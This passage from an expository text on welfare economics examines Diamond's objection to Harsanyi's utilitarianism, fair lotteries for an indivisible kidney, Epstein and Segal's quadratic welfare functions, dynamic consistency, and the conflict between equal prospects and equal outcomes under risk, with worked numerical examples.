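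The case also assumes that the two patients are equally well off, not just that they would gain equally. Suppose the kidney would raise Ann's utility from 10 to 11 and Bob's from 0 to 1, on a scale that lets us compare their levels of well-being. The total is 11 whoever gets it, but Bob is much worse off, and many people would give him the kidney without a toss. As Mongin and Pivato report, Sen pointed out in 1970 that Diamond's objection requires us to compare people's levels of utility, whereas adding utilities requires us to compare only their gains. If we rescale each patient's utility to run from 0 to 1, we lose the difference in levels and can't tell this case from the original.

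### Statewise dominance

Statewise dominance, like expected utility, conflicts with Diamond's judgement. Under this principle, one policy is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the coin lands. Suppose society finds it equally good for Ann or Bob to have the kidney, and compare giving it to Ann with tossing a coin for it. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney under both policies. If it lands tails, Ann gets it under the gift and Bob gets it under the toss, which society finds equally good. Each policy is therefore at least as good as the other, so society must be indifferent between them.

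This argument doesn't add utilities or use probabilities, so it would work just as well for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. It also applies to a society that judges each outcome by its worst-off member, or that gives extra weight to equality in the final outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that no theory can favour the toss if it first values each outcome without regard to its chances and then combines those values. Diamond aimed his example at Harsanyi, but it is also a problem for many egalitarians.

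Using fairness only to break ties does not reconcile Diamond's judgement with statewise dominance. In the form that the judgement contradicts, the principle implies that the gift and the toss are equally good, so fairness cannot make the toss better. If holding the toss makes the outcomes even slightly worse, the usual strict version of the principle implies that the gift is better. Suppose the kidney deteriorates slightly while the staff arrange the draw, so that the winner's utility is 0.99. The gift then has a better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. Anyone who would still hold the draw has to reject statewise dominance or describe the outcomes differently.

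### Does society have to be rational in the same way as a person?

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article, asking whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", meaning from the axioms of expected utility. He went further in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), calling these axioms "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". Sen answered that this begs the question. Everyone agrees that society should be rational, and Diamond's example tests whether rationality requires these axioms.

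The argument behind Harsanyi's confidence is that a coin can't land both heads and tails, so what would have happened on tails seems irrelevant to how good the result is on heads. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, illustrate this with a meal. Someone who likes a steak and a bottle of wine equally may prefer some of each, because the two go well together. But a lottery gives this person either the steak or the wine, so how well they go together is no reason to prefer the lottery to getting either one for certain.

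The argument is less convincing when a lottery affects two people. If the coin lands heads, Bob can ask why he didn't get the kidney, and the hospital can answer that he would have got it on tails. So what would have happened on tails helps justify what happens on heads. Harsanyi could reply that the chance did Bob no good, because he is just as ill as if he had never had it. The disagreement is about whether a chance that came to nothing still counts in favour of how the hospital treated Bob, and calling one answer rational does not resolve it.

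### Putting unfairness into the outcome

Broome defended a response that keeps the axioms but redescribes the outcomes. Going without a kidney because the hospital simply chose Ann is worse than going without one after losing a fair draw. Suppose that unfair treatment lowers Bob's utility by 0.1. The gift then gives the patients (1, −0.1), with a total of 0.9, while the toss still has a total of 1. Society prefers the toss, and statewise dominance no longer forbids this, because the gift now has a worse outcome than the toss if the coin lands heads.

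This works easily if Bob resents the way the hospital treated him. It is harder if he never finds out, or doesn't care. We could say that unfair treatment is bad for him anyway, but then his utility no longer represents only his own preferences. Or we could say that unfairness is bad without being bad for anyone. In that case it can't enter Ann's or Bob's utility, and the ex ante Pareto principle requires society to ignore it whenever both patients are indifferent.

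Broome's account of fairness shows why fairness is only one consideration among several. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argues that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. In a passage that *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes, he writes that people with equal claims have been treated with "perfect fairness" as long as they all get the same amount, however small. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be perfectly fair to Ann and Bob, but one of them could use it. A draw ensures that one of them gets the kidney and gives them equal chances, though it can't give them equal results.

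Redescribing outcomes can also make the axioms empty. The Allais answers, for example, satisfy expected utility if winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from winning nothing in other circumstances. Even a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could claim that A chosen over B differs from A when C was available. If every difference counts, no pattern of choice violates the axioms. We therefore need a principle for deciding which differences matter, and the claim that unfairness matters is a moral judgement that the axioms can't supply. Harsanyi's theorem would then give the form of the calculation, but the most disputed input would come from outside the theorem.

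Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Diamond's insight requires careful descriptions of outcomes, but they question whether we can always supply them without contradiction. A contradiction might arise because the vNM theorem covers every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that give one of them for certain. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" is an outcome, one of these lotteries gives it with probability 1, but a draw that Ann is certain to win is not fair.

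FLAW has the same difficulty. If we list "Ann wins a fair draw" as an alternative with utilities (1, 0) and "Bob wins a fair draw" as one with utilities (0, 1), the formula scores each at 0 and the unfair gift at 0.05. This ranks the gift below the draw, as intended, but it also treats Ann's certain victory in a fair draw as something the hospital could choose.

### Leaving fairness to another measure

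Gonczarowski and Segev avoid these difficulties by leaving fairness to a separate measure. In their view, the gift and the toss should have the same FLAW score because neither wastes anything.

The hospital must still combine the two measures to decide. Suppose it measures unfairness by the gap between the patients' expected utilities, multiplies the gap by 0.2 and adds FLAW. The gift scores 0.2 and the toss scores 0, so the hospital prefers the toss. Now suppose that arranging the toss damages the kidney, so that the winner's utility is only 0.9. Each patient's expected utility falls to 0.45, and the toss has a FLAW of 0.05. With no gap between the patients, its combined score is also 0.05, and the hospital still prefers it. If the hospital multiplied the gap by 0.04 instead, the gift would score 0.04 and the hospital would prefer the gift.

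The multiplier therefore determines how much efficiency the hospital will give up for equal chances, and FLAW does not determine what it should be. With two people, any multiplier below 0.5 satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle. Raising one person's expected utility by 0.1 reduces the average loss by 0.05 and widens the gap by at most 0.1, so the combined score always falls.

But the combined score does not average over outcomes. When the draw has no cost, the toss scores 0, although giving the kidney to either patient for certain scores 0.2. Some such departure is inevitable because, by Harsanyi's theorem, a final ranking that followed both expected utility and the ex ante Pareto principle would again be a weighted sum of utilities, and the fairness measure could only change the weights. Gonczarowski and Segev's reply is a good defence of FLAW as a measure of efficiency, but not of a risk-neutral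 rule for the decision itself.

### Formulas that value the toss

We can build a concern for chances into the formula for social value instead of using two measures. The simplest way is to apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each person's expected utility and add the results. Grant and colleagues call this form *generalized utilitarianism*. It resembles prioritarianism applied before the coin lands.

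Epstein and Segal propose a quadratic formula. For two people with expected utilities u₁ and u₂, one version is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If λ were 1, W would be (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks lotteries exactly as the sum does. Lower values of λ give more weight to equality between people's expected utilities. At λ = 0, only the product counts.

| Ann's chance of the kidney | Sum | Sum of square roots | Quadratic with λ = 0.5 |
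|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.41 | 0.75 |

On both of the curved formulas, even a 10% chance for Bob is better than none, and a fair toss is best.

The formulas also determine how much risk of wasting the kidney society would accept in order to hold a draw. Suppose the kidney might spoil during the draw, leaving each patient with a chance q of getting a working kidney. With λ = 0.5, the value of the draw is 0.5(2q²) + 2q² = 3q², which exceeds the gift's 0.5 when q is above about 0.41. Society would therefore hold the draw even with an 18% risk that nobody got the kidney. With the sum of square roots, it would accept a risk of almost 50%. With λ = 0.9, it would accept less than 3%. Someone who thinks a draw is worth holding only when this risk is very small can thus choose a formula close to the sum.

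### Why a quadratic?

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for individuals, along with a strong version of the ex ante Pareto principle. For society, they assume continuity and replace independence with two conditions.

- *Randomisation preference.* If society is indifferent between lotteries L and M, but someone prefers L and someone else prefers M, then society prefers a fair coin toss between L and M to either of them.
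- *Mixture symmetry.* If society is indifferent between L and M, then it is also indifferent between a 75% chance of L with M otherwise and a 25% chance of L with M otherwise. The same holds for any other odds and their reverse.

If society is indifferent between lotteries L and M, independence makes every mixture of them exactly as good as L, so independence implies mixture symmetry. Mixture symmetry alone allows a fair toss between L and M to be better than either. Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by saying that if society is indifferent, the claims of those who prefer L and those who prefer M must balance, so favouring a 75–25 mixture over a 25–75 mixture would show a bias towards one side.

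They prove that society satisfies all of these conditions exactly when a quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents its preferences. The function must increase with each person's expected utility and give a higher value to a mixture of two equally good but different points than to either point. Quadratic functions satisfy mixture symmetry because, as the probability of L rises from 0 to 1, people's expected utilities move along a straight line and the function's value traces a parabola. If the parabola has the same height at both ends, it is symmetrical about the middle, so it also has the same height at 25% and 75%.

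The sum of square roots fails this test. It gives the points (4, 0) and (1, 1) the same value, 2. A 75% chance of the first and a 25% chance of the second gives expected utilities of (3.25, 0.25) and a value of 2.30, while reversing the odds gives (1.75, 0.75) and a value of 2.19. A society using this rule is therefore indifferent between the points but prefers odds that favour the first. It is debatable whether this is a serious fault, since the two points are not mirror images of each other.

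Epstein and Segal also consider a case with three equally good lotteries. Society's indifference to swapping the probabilities of L and M, with the probability of the third unchanged, may seem plausible. If the third lottery is M itself, however, this indifference would make every mixture of L and M equally good, and randomising would have no value. They reply that the third lottery destroys the symmetry between L and M. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the appeal to symmetry must be carefully limited to leave room for the toss.

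The quadratic formula needs more information about utility than a sum does, because squares and products depend on where we put the zero of each person's scale. If we add 1 to Ann's and Bob's utilities and keep λ at 0.5, the gift yields utilities of (2, 1) and has a value of 6.5, while the risky draw gives each patient 1 + q and has a value of 3(1 + q)². Society now holds the draw only if the risk of spoiling the kidney is below 6%, instead of 18%. To interpret this version of the formula, Epstein and Segal assume that people's utilities have a common unit and a meaningful zero. Mongin and Pivato point out that Sen's objection that vNM utilities may not measure well-being applies to a quadratic as well as to Harsanyi's sum.

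### When people value chances for their own sake

Another explanation for preferring the toss is that a half chance of the kidney may be worth more than half as much as the kidney. If it is worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss is worth 1.2 in total and the gift is worth 1. Society can then prefer the toss by adding up what each option is worth to people. But Ann and Bob then violate the vNM axioms, which make a half chance worth exactly half by construction.

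Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) show that Diamond's judgement depends on how people's attitudes to risk compare with society's attitude to inequality. Suppose the prize is 100 pounds that only one person can have. Let c be the certain sum that Ann and Bob each find as good as a 50% chance of the prize. Let e be the sum for which society is indifferent between giving e to each of them and giving 100 pounds to one and nothing to the other. By the ex ante Pareto principle, tossing a coin for the prize is as good as giving each of them c. Giving the prize to one of them without a toss is, by definition, as good as giving each of them e. Society therefore prefers the toss exactly when c is greater than e.

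If Ann and Bob both have the square-root utility curve, c is 25 pounds. For a society that adds their utilities, e is also 25 pounds, because 2 × √25 = √100 + √0. That society is therefore indifferent about the toss. A society prefers the toss only if it is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk.

This makes some popular alternatives to expected utility unhelpful to Diamond. In *rank-dependent* theories, the weight of a result depends partly on how it ranks among the possible results, and cautious people give extra weight to the worse ones. This lowers c, which makes the toss less attractive. Bradley and Stefánsson find that such theories can support Diamond's judgement only under specific assumptions that seem ad hoc. They prefer a theory in which people can care about chances directly and can value going from no chance to a half chance more than going from a half chance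 to certainty.

The theory fits the case of a patient who values having some hope, but it fits less well with the idea that the hospital owes Bob a fair chance regardless of how he feels about chances. Many people would still want a draw even if Ann and Bob cared only about whether they got the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson allow for this view by letting society value an equal distribution of chances in its own right, as the curved formulas also do.

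### Why not toss again?

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who can give a present to either of her two children but prefers to decide by a random draw. Her preference has the same structure as Diamond's. Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between Ann and Bob, and Ann wins. She can now give Ann the present or toss again. If she still prefers a toss to giving the present to either child, she will toss again. She will have the same reason to ignore each later result, so she will never give the present to anyone.

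The charge against her is *dynamic inconsistency*, which means making a plan and then departing from it although nothing unexpected has happened. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions behind this charge. The first, *consequentialism* in a special sense, is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The second, *reduction*, is that a plan with several stages is exactly as good as a single lottery with the same final probabilities.

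The quadratic formula with λ = 0.5 shows how the conflict arises. Before the toss, the mother can plan to accept the result, which gives each child a 50% chance and has a value of 0.75. Or she can plan to toss again only if Ann wins, which lowers Ann's chance to 25% and has a value of about 0.69. She therefore plans to accept the result. But once Ann has won, consequentialism requires the mother to ignore the chance that Bob has already had. Giving Ann the present then has a value of 0.5, while a new toss has a value of 0.75, so she abandons her plan.

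Machina answers by rejecting consequentialism. He argues that Bob has had his chance, so his claim is no longer equal to Ann's. Epstein and Segal turn this into a rule for updating social preferences. After the coin lands, society values each remaining option by combining it with what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, using the original probabilities. Giving Ann the present then still has a value of 0.75, and tossing again a value of about 0.69. The mother therefore accepts the result, as does a hospital that follows the same rule. Epstein and Segal think that respect for the procedure makes this rule especially appealing for society, and that a planner who kept tossing would lose all credibility.

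Not everyone accepts this kind of commitment. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rational people take their own future choices as given when they plan, and don't simply resolve to stick to a plan. On that view, a mother who knew she would always want another toss might give the present away without any toss. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that she can plan in this way and still value fairness. If equal chances matter in themselves, she can reasonably take account of chances that have passed, and treat a two-stage lottery differently from a single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

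Valuing the toss also gives her a reason to avoid information. Suppose the coin has landed but is still covered. She can fairly assign heads to Ann and tails to Bob if nobody has seen it, but if she looks first, assigning the sides amounts to choosing the child. Critics treat her refusal to look as a sign of irrationality, because free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off. But a referee who refuses to look at a coin before a player calls is not irrational, because looking would spoil the procedure.

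Consistency also has less attractive consequences. Epstein and Segal describe two people who must share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health. The health is worth 10 units of utility to whoever receives it. For either person, one unit of money is worth 2 units of utility and two units are worth 3. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7.

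Suppose Ann wins the health. If society still multiplied utilities, it would give both units of money to Bob, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. The updated rule instead maximises u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where u₁ is Ann's utility. Dividing the money equally scores 24 + 144 + 4 = 172, and giving it all to Bob scores 30 + 120 + 6 = 156, so society keeps to the plan. The rule gives Ann's utility extra weight because Bob would have done better if the toss had gone the other way. Many people would rather compensate Bob for his bad luck, and they care about equality after the toss as well as before it.

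### Has nature already tossed the coin?

Harsanyi also replied to Diamond that even if random selection were fair, society wouldn't need to add any, because accidents of birth and life history already provide it. He asked why anyone should consider a "bureaucratic lottery" fairer than the "great biological lottery" of nature. On this view, each of us could have been either Ann or Bob before birth. Someone who imagines an equal chance of being each patient, as in the impartial observer theorem, has a 50% chance of getting the kidney under both the gift and the toss.

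Epstein and Segal partly agree. In their formula, randomising has value only when society is indifferent between the options, and an earlier natural lottery may have ended that indifference. Harsanyi had asked whether society should use genetic engineering to redistribute people's genes at random. Under Epstein and Segal's updating rule, if we start from a point before birth when everyone had an equal chance of each set of genes, the lottery has already taken place and society should not hold another. Sen noted that a utilitarian who only adds utilities would be indifferent to the redistribution.

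They make the same point with a future in which transplants have no cost or risk. When someone's organ fails, society could accept this or force a randomly chosen person to exchange organs with the patient. Either way, one person has the failed organ, so the sum of utilities is the same. Most people would reject the forced exchange, and the updated formula also ranks it as worse. This uses Harsanyi's examples against him, though a utilitarian could answer that a real policy of seizing organs would cause fear and other harms that the example leaves out.

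The difficulty is deciding when the process began. Suppose society must send one of two people to war, and they differ only in eye colour. It could always draft the person with green eyes and say that nature assigned the colours at random. Under Epstein and Segal's formula, a new draw is better if society is indifferent about which of them to send, but the formula doesn't determine whether society should be indifferent. If a lottery before birth counts, the green-eyed person has already had a fair chance. By the same reasoning, so have people born into poverty or illness, which few defenders of fair lotteries would accept.

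Grant and colleagues challenge Harsanyi's assumption that the two kinds of lottery are equivalent. They distinguish *accidents of birth*, the observer's imagined chances of being each person, from *life chances*, the real risks that people face during their lives. The observer in their theory has to satisfy independence only for accidents of birth. Individuals satisfy it for life chances, and the observer accepts their preferences, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Grant and colleagues also assume that whenever someone prefers one lottery to another, someone else has the opposite preference. Social value must then take the form

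V = Σ zᵢφᵢ(EUᵢ),

where zᵢ is the observer's chance of being person i, and φᵢ is an increasing function that may differ from person to person.

The functions are concave exactly when the observer likes life chances at least as much as equivalent accidents of birth. They are straight lines, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum, exactly when the observer is indifferent between the two. Given the other assumptions, treating a real toss as no better than an imaginary one before birth is therefore equivalent to choosing the sum, so the appeal to a lottery of life does not independently support adding utilities.

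The theorem doesn't show that the observer ought to prefer real chances. Grant and colleagues describe a society whose members all hate risk and an observer who hardly minds it. This observer might want people's fates settled by the time they are born, to spare them the discomfort of uncertainty. The functions would then curve the other way, and the observer would rather give the kidney to Ann outright than make both patients wait for a coin toss.

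## Can the measure register unequal outcomes or shared disasters?

Diamond's objection concerns the chances people receive, but two lotteries can give everyone the same chances and still produce very different outcomes. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann and Bob each get a utility of 1 or 0. With an *opposed coin*, one gets 1 and the other gets 0. With a *shared coin*, both get 1 or both get 0.

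| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Shared coin | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Each person's chances are the same with either coin, as with the lotteries over fruit, so the Pareto principle alone requires society to be indifferent between the coins. FLAW also gives them the same score in any problem where it can score both, because it depends only on people's expected utilities.

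Many people think one coin is worse than the other, but they disagree about which. The opposed coin always gives one person 1 and the other nothing. The shared coin never creates inequality, but half the time it leaves both with nothing. A society that wants equal outcomes will prefer the shared coin, while one that fears shared disasters will prefer the opposed coin. Either preference violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

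### The price of equal outcomes

A society can favour equal outcomes by valuing each outcome with a formula that penalises inequality and then averaging these values. Mongin and Pivato compare two lotteries using a formula that adds the square roots of people's utilities, as a prioritarian might once the outcome is known.

| | Heads | Tails | Each person expects | Sum of square roots, heads or tails |
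|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Second lottery | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

Society prefers the second lottery's outcome whichever way the coin lands, but Ann and Bob both prefer the first lottery. Choosing the second gives a more equal result but lowers each person's expected utility by half a unit.

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, prove that every formula that favours equality will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference if society applies it to each outcome and then averages the results. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a certain utility of 100, which society could replace with a fair coin toss between (120, 80) and (80, 120). Each would still expect 100, but both outcomes of the toss are less equal with the same total, so the formula values both less. If both people's utilities in both outcomes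 are then raised by a small enough amount, and the formula has no sudden jumps, society still prefers the certain 100, although Ann and Bob both expect more from the toss and so prefer it.

When a risk threatens everyone but strikes only a few, a policy to prevent it can require each person to give up much more than they would choose to. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 100, and a disaster will reduce one of them, at random, to 0. Each person's expected utility is 99, so each would give up at most 1 unit to prevent the disaster. If social welfare is the sum of the square roots of utilities, it is 99 × 10 = 990 after the disaster. If everyone gives up 1.99 units to prevent it, social welfare is 100 × √98.01, which is also 990. This measure would therefore justify taking up to 1.99 units from each person, almost twice what anyone would choose to give up. Adler and Sanchirico expect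 the same pattern in policies on pandemics, terrorism and natural disasters, and they think a society that cares about equality should accept it.

### Equal chances against equal outcomes

Equal chances and equal outcomes can also conflict when Ann and Bob disagree. Adler and Sanchirico compare a guaranteed outcome of (3, 1) with a fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4).

| | Expected utilities | Expected total | Sum of square roots of expected utilities | Expected sum of square roots |
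|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) for certain | (3, 1) | 4 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Coin toss | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

Ann prefers the certain outcome (3, 1) and Bob prefers the toss, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. The toss gives them equal prospects but always ends with a gap of 4, while the certain outcome has a gap of 2. An egalitarian who cares about equal prospects chooses the toss, and one who cares about equal outcomes chooses the certain outcome.

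Both egalitarians use the same formula, but the first applies it to people's expected utilities and the second to their utilities in each outcome. Adler and Sanchirico show that the two methods always agree only if the formula is a weighted sum. Adding utilities therefore avoids the choice between the two kinds of equality, because it gives no weight to either.

Whether society applies a formula to people's prospects or to their outcomes can change which policy it chooses. Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people are often more willing to rescue an identified person than to prevent a larger number of future deaths. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) treats this as a conflict between prospects and outcomes. Suppose a trapped miner will die without a rescue. For the same money, safety work could remove a 0.15% risk of death from each of 1,000 other miners, saving 1.5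 lives on average. Let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0. If society adds the square roots of people's chances of survival, the rescue raises the sum by 1 and the safety work by only 0.75, so society chooses the rescue. If it applies the formula to outcomes, it counts survivors and chooses the safety work.

### The price of avoiding shared losses

Society might care less about inequality than about the risk of very low total utility. It could then value each outcome at the square root of its total utility and average the results.

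| | Expected utilities | Expected square root of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 0.45 each for certain | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.95 |
| Shared coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |

This society prefers a certain 0.45 for each person to the shared coin, although Ann and Bob both prefer the coin. Inequality can't justify this choice, because the two people end up equal either way. The society ranks the opposed coin highest, even though it leaves one person with nothing, because the total is always 1.

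*Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle* (Al-Najjar and Pomatto, 2018) studies shared risk in large populations. It scales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Society values an outcome at φ(average utility), where φ is increasing, and ranks lotteries by the expected value of φ. If φ is concave, society dislikes shared risk.

They derive this rule by applying the Pareto principle only to lotteries in which people's risks are independent. They also assume that if two groups make up the same share of the population, it is equally good to give either group its best outcomes and everyone else their worst. When millions of people face independent risks, good and bad luck cancel out and the average is almost certain, so society ranks such lotteries by average expected utility. If everyone's fate depends on one event, the average is uncertain and the ranking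 depends on the shape of φ.

Suppose φ is the square root, and a new drug is equally likely to help 80% of people or 20%. Every patient then has a 50% chance of benefiting. Society values the drug at 0.5√0.8 + 0.5√0.2 ≈ 0.67, about the same as a drug that always helps 45% of people (√0.45 ≈ 0.67). It would therefore prefer an established drug that always helps 46%, even though every patient would have a better chance with the new one.

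The rule works less well for small groups. If Ann and Bob each toss their own coin for a utility of 1 or 0, there is a 25% chance that both get nothing. The expected square root of their total utility is about 0.85, compared with 0.95 if each gets 0.45 for certain. Society therefore prefers the certain outcome, although Ann and Bob both prefer the coin tosses. This violates even the restricted Pareto principle. Al-Najjar and Pomatto prove that such violations shrink towards zero as the population grows. They also note that φ doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes that are certain, so a society with this rule is as indifferent to inequality as one that adds utilities.

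### Fair risks and catastrophes

In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney identified a related conflict in decisions about risks of death. Three policies for a group of two people illustrate it.

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob dies for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each person has a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both live or both die, with equal chances | 50% | 0% | 50% |

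Someone who wants people to share risk equally prefers separate risks to Bob's certain death, while someone who wants to avoid catastrophes prefers one certain death to a 50% chance of two. Both views seem reasonable, and one might hope to hold both.

A society that judges policies by averaging a value attached to the number of deaths can't hold both views. As Fleurbaey explains, going from the first policy to the second moves 50 percentage points of probability away from one death, with 25 going to no deaths and 25 to two deaths. Going from the second policy to the third makes the same change. If the first change is an improvement, the second must be too, so the shared risk ranks best.

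Fleurbaey thinks we should give up catastrophe avoidance as a basic principle. If ten people could each gain $10, a 10% chance that they all gain seems fairer than a certain gain for one of them. By symmetry, he argues, a 10% risk that they all lose $10 is better than a certain loss for one, and he treats death as a larger loss of the same kind. But this reasoning may not extend from small losses to death, and Fleurbaey allows that society might want as few victims as possible when losses are severe. He also notes that killing a whole population prevents all its descendants from existing. Such a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths because those descendants are lost too, so society can prefer to avoid it without being averse to shared risk as such.

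### Mixing the two kinds of equality

When comparing the two coins with simply giving Ann 1 and Bob 0, many egalitarians would rank the shared coin first, the opposed coin second and the gift last. Looking only at prospects makes the two coins equal, and looking only at outcomes makes the opposed coin equal to the gift. In 1997 Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a mixture that separates all three. It uses a function related to the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. For two people, the function gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the better-off person:

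G = (3 × lower utility + higher utility)/4.

The value of a lottery is then

αG(expected utilities) + (1 − α) × expected G of the outcomes,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal prospects. The table uses α = 0.5.

| | G of expected utilities | Expected G of outcomes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to Ann | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Opposed coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 each for certain | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
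| Shared coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mixture ranks the gift and the two coins in the intended order, but it has the faults of both its parts. It ranks a guaranteed 0.45 each above the opposed coin, although both people prefer the coin. It also ranks the opposed coin above the gift, which violates statewise dominance if society is indifferent to whether Ann or Bob has the 1. Mongin and Pivato report that Fleurbaey made this objection in 2010 to weighted averages of this type.

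Whether society accepts a policy can depend on α. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) gives an example in which workers in two equally large sectors earn $1,000 a month. Opening the country to trade leaves wages in the first sector unchanged, but wages in the second become $1,500 if foreign demand is strong and $600 if it is weak. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, G is 1,012.5 for expected wages under trade, and the expected G of actual wages is 912.5. Without trade, both figures are 1,000. Society therefore allows trade only if α is above 0.875. At any lower value it refuses, even though trade raises expected wages in the second sector and leaves wages in the first unchanged.

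Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler also describe a larger family of rules. Each rule has a list of weightings, and each weighting assigns a weight to every person in every possible state. The rule values a lottery at the lowest weighted average on the list. The function G is the simplest example. It is the lower of two averages, one that puts three quarters of the weight on Ann and one that puts three quarters on Bob. Mongin and Pivato object that it is unclear how to choose a rule from this family or what the weights mean.

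Gajdos and Maurin ask instead what any reasonable compromise must look like. Their main premise is that society should prefer one lottery to another if it gives each person at least as good a prospect and leads to at least as good a distribution in every state, with an improvement somewhere. This premise is weak enough to let society choose either lottery in the example with expected utilities of 45 and 44.5, where one lottery is better by prospects and the other by outcomes. Together with conditions such as indifference to the currency in which we express incomes, it implies that a lottery's value lies strictly between its value by prospects and its value by outcomes, whenever these differ.

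The theorem rules out both pure views but doesn't determine the position between them. The weight on prospects may vary from one lottery to another. Gajdos and Maurin also work with incomes and make no assumptions about individuals' preferences, so their compromise doesn't show how much of the ex ante Pareto principle society can keep.

### Replacing each outcome with an equal one

Fleurbaey's 2010 article, *Assessing risky social situations*, keeps statewise dominance in full and the Pareto principle in part. For each outcome, society finds the *equally distributed equivalent*, e, which is the utility that would be just as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. Society then ranks lotteries by the expected value of e. If it judges outcomes by the sum of square roots, then for two people

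e = [(√u₁ + √u₂)/2]².

The outcome (9, 81) has an e of 36, and (25, 64) has an e of 42.25. The opposed coin always gives an e of 0.25. The shared coin gives an e of 1 or 0, so its expected e is 0.5.

In the 2006 version, Fleurbaey derives this rule from two main premises. The first is that replacing an outcome with one that society finds equally good must not change the value of a lottery. The second is that society must follow the Pareto principle for lotteries in which people end up equal whatever happens. Replacing every outcome with its equal equivalent therefore turns any lottery into an equally good one in which everybody shares the same fate, and the Pareto principle ranks such lotteries by expected e. The derivation also assumes continuity and that more utility for everyone is better.

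Fleurbaey's rule can count inequality as bad without making society more cautious than its members when they all share the same fate. Adding the square roots of people's utilities does make society more cautious in that case.

| Value of a lottery | Opposed coin | 0.45 each for certain | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of utilities | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |
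| Expected square root of the total | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Expected e | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Fleurbaey's rule ranks the shared coin above a certain 0.45 each, as both people do. But it ranks the opposed coin below 0.45 each, even though both people prefer the coin. It also gives the opposed coin the same value as the gift, so Diamond's objection still applies. Fleurbaey suggests that society can still prefer the opposed coin to the gift if it counts hope as part of how well a life goes, which works only if people do benefit from having hope.

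The rule also makes society prefer shared risks to independent ones. Al-Najjar and Pomatto show that in Fleurbaey's rule this preference accompanies the dislike of inequality, because a risk that everyone shares creates no inequality. Independent risks make the total more stable but leave some people worse off than others.

For two people, the sum of square roots equals 2√e, so a society that uses it is averse both to inequality and to risk in e. Aversion to inequality counts against the opposed coin, and aversion to risk in e counts against the shared coin. The two effects cancel exactly here, so the coins have the same value. If society averaged the fourth root of e instead, the opposed coin would score 0.71 and the shared coin 0.5. Al-Najjar and Pomatto suggest a general rule of this kind, with one function for inequality and another for shared risk, but they don't know which axioms would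 support it.

### Should society overrule a unanimous preference?

Ann and Bob agree about the probabilities in these examples, so we can't dismiss their unanimity as the product of conflicting beliefs. If both prefer the opposed coin to 0.45 for certain, a society that imposes the 0.45 needs some other reason to overrule them.

Fleurbaey reports that Hammond and Broome both firmly defend the Pareto principle. The principle is appealing because, as long as Ann's and Bob's own chances stay the same, changing how their luck is connected makes no difference to either of them, so neither has a complaint about the opposed coin that they wouldn't also have about the shared coin. If society refuses the opposed coin, it goes against the wishes of everyone it is supposed to serve.

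Fleurbaey replies by imagining an observer who knows how the coin will land. Suppose this observer dislikes inequality enough to prefer 0.45 each to one person having 1 and the other nothing. The observer would reject the opposed coin whether it was going to land heads or tails. We can predict this judgement without knowing the result, so Fleurbaey thinks we should follow it. With the shared coin, the observer would choose the coin if it was going to land heads and 0.45 each if tails. We don't know how it will land, so we have no better guide than Ann's and Bob's own preferences.

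This gives a principled reason for applying the Pareto principle to shared risks but not to opposed ones, but it depends on the observer's dislike of inequality. An observer who adds utilities would accept the opposed coin, as Ann and Bob do, because its total is 1 rather than 0.9. Fleurbaey proves that the sum of utilities follows from four assumptions together: his principle about equally good outcomes, the full Pareto principle, impartiality, and the assumption that more for everyone is better. The imagined observer can therefore guide how an egalitarian treats risk, but it isn't an argument for egalitarianism.

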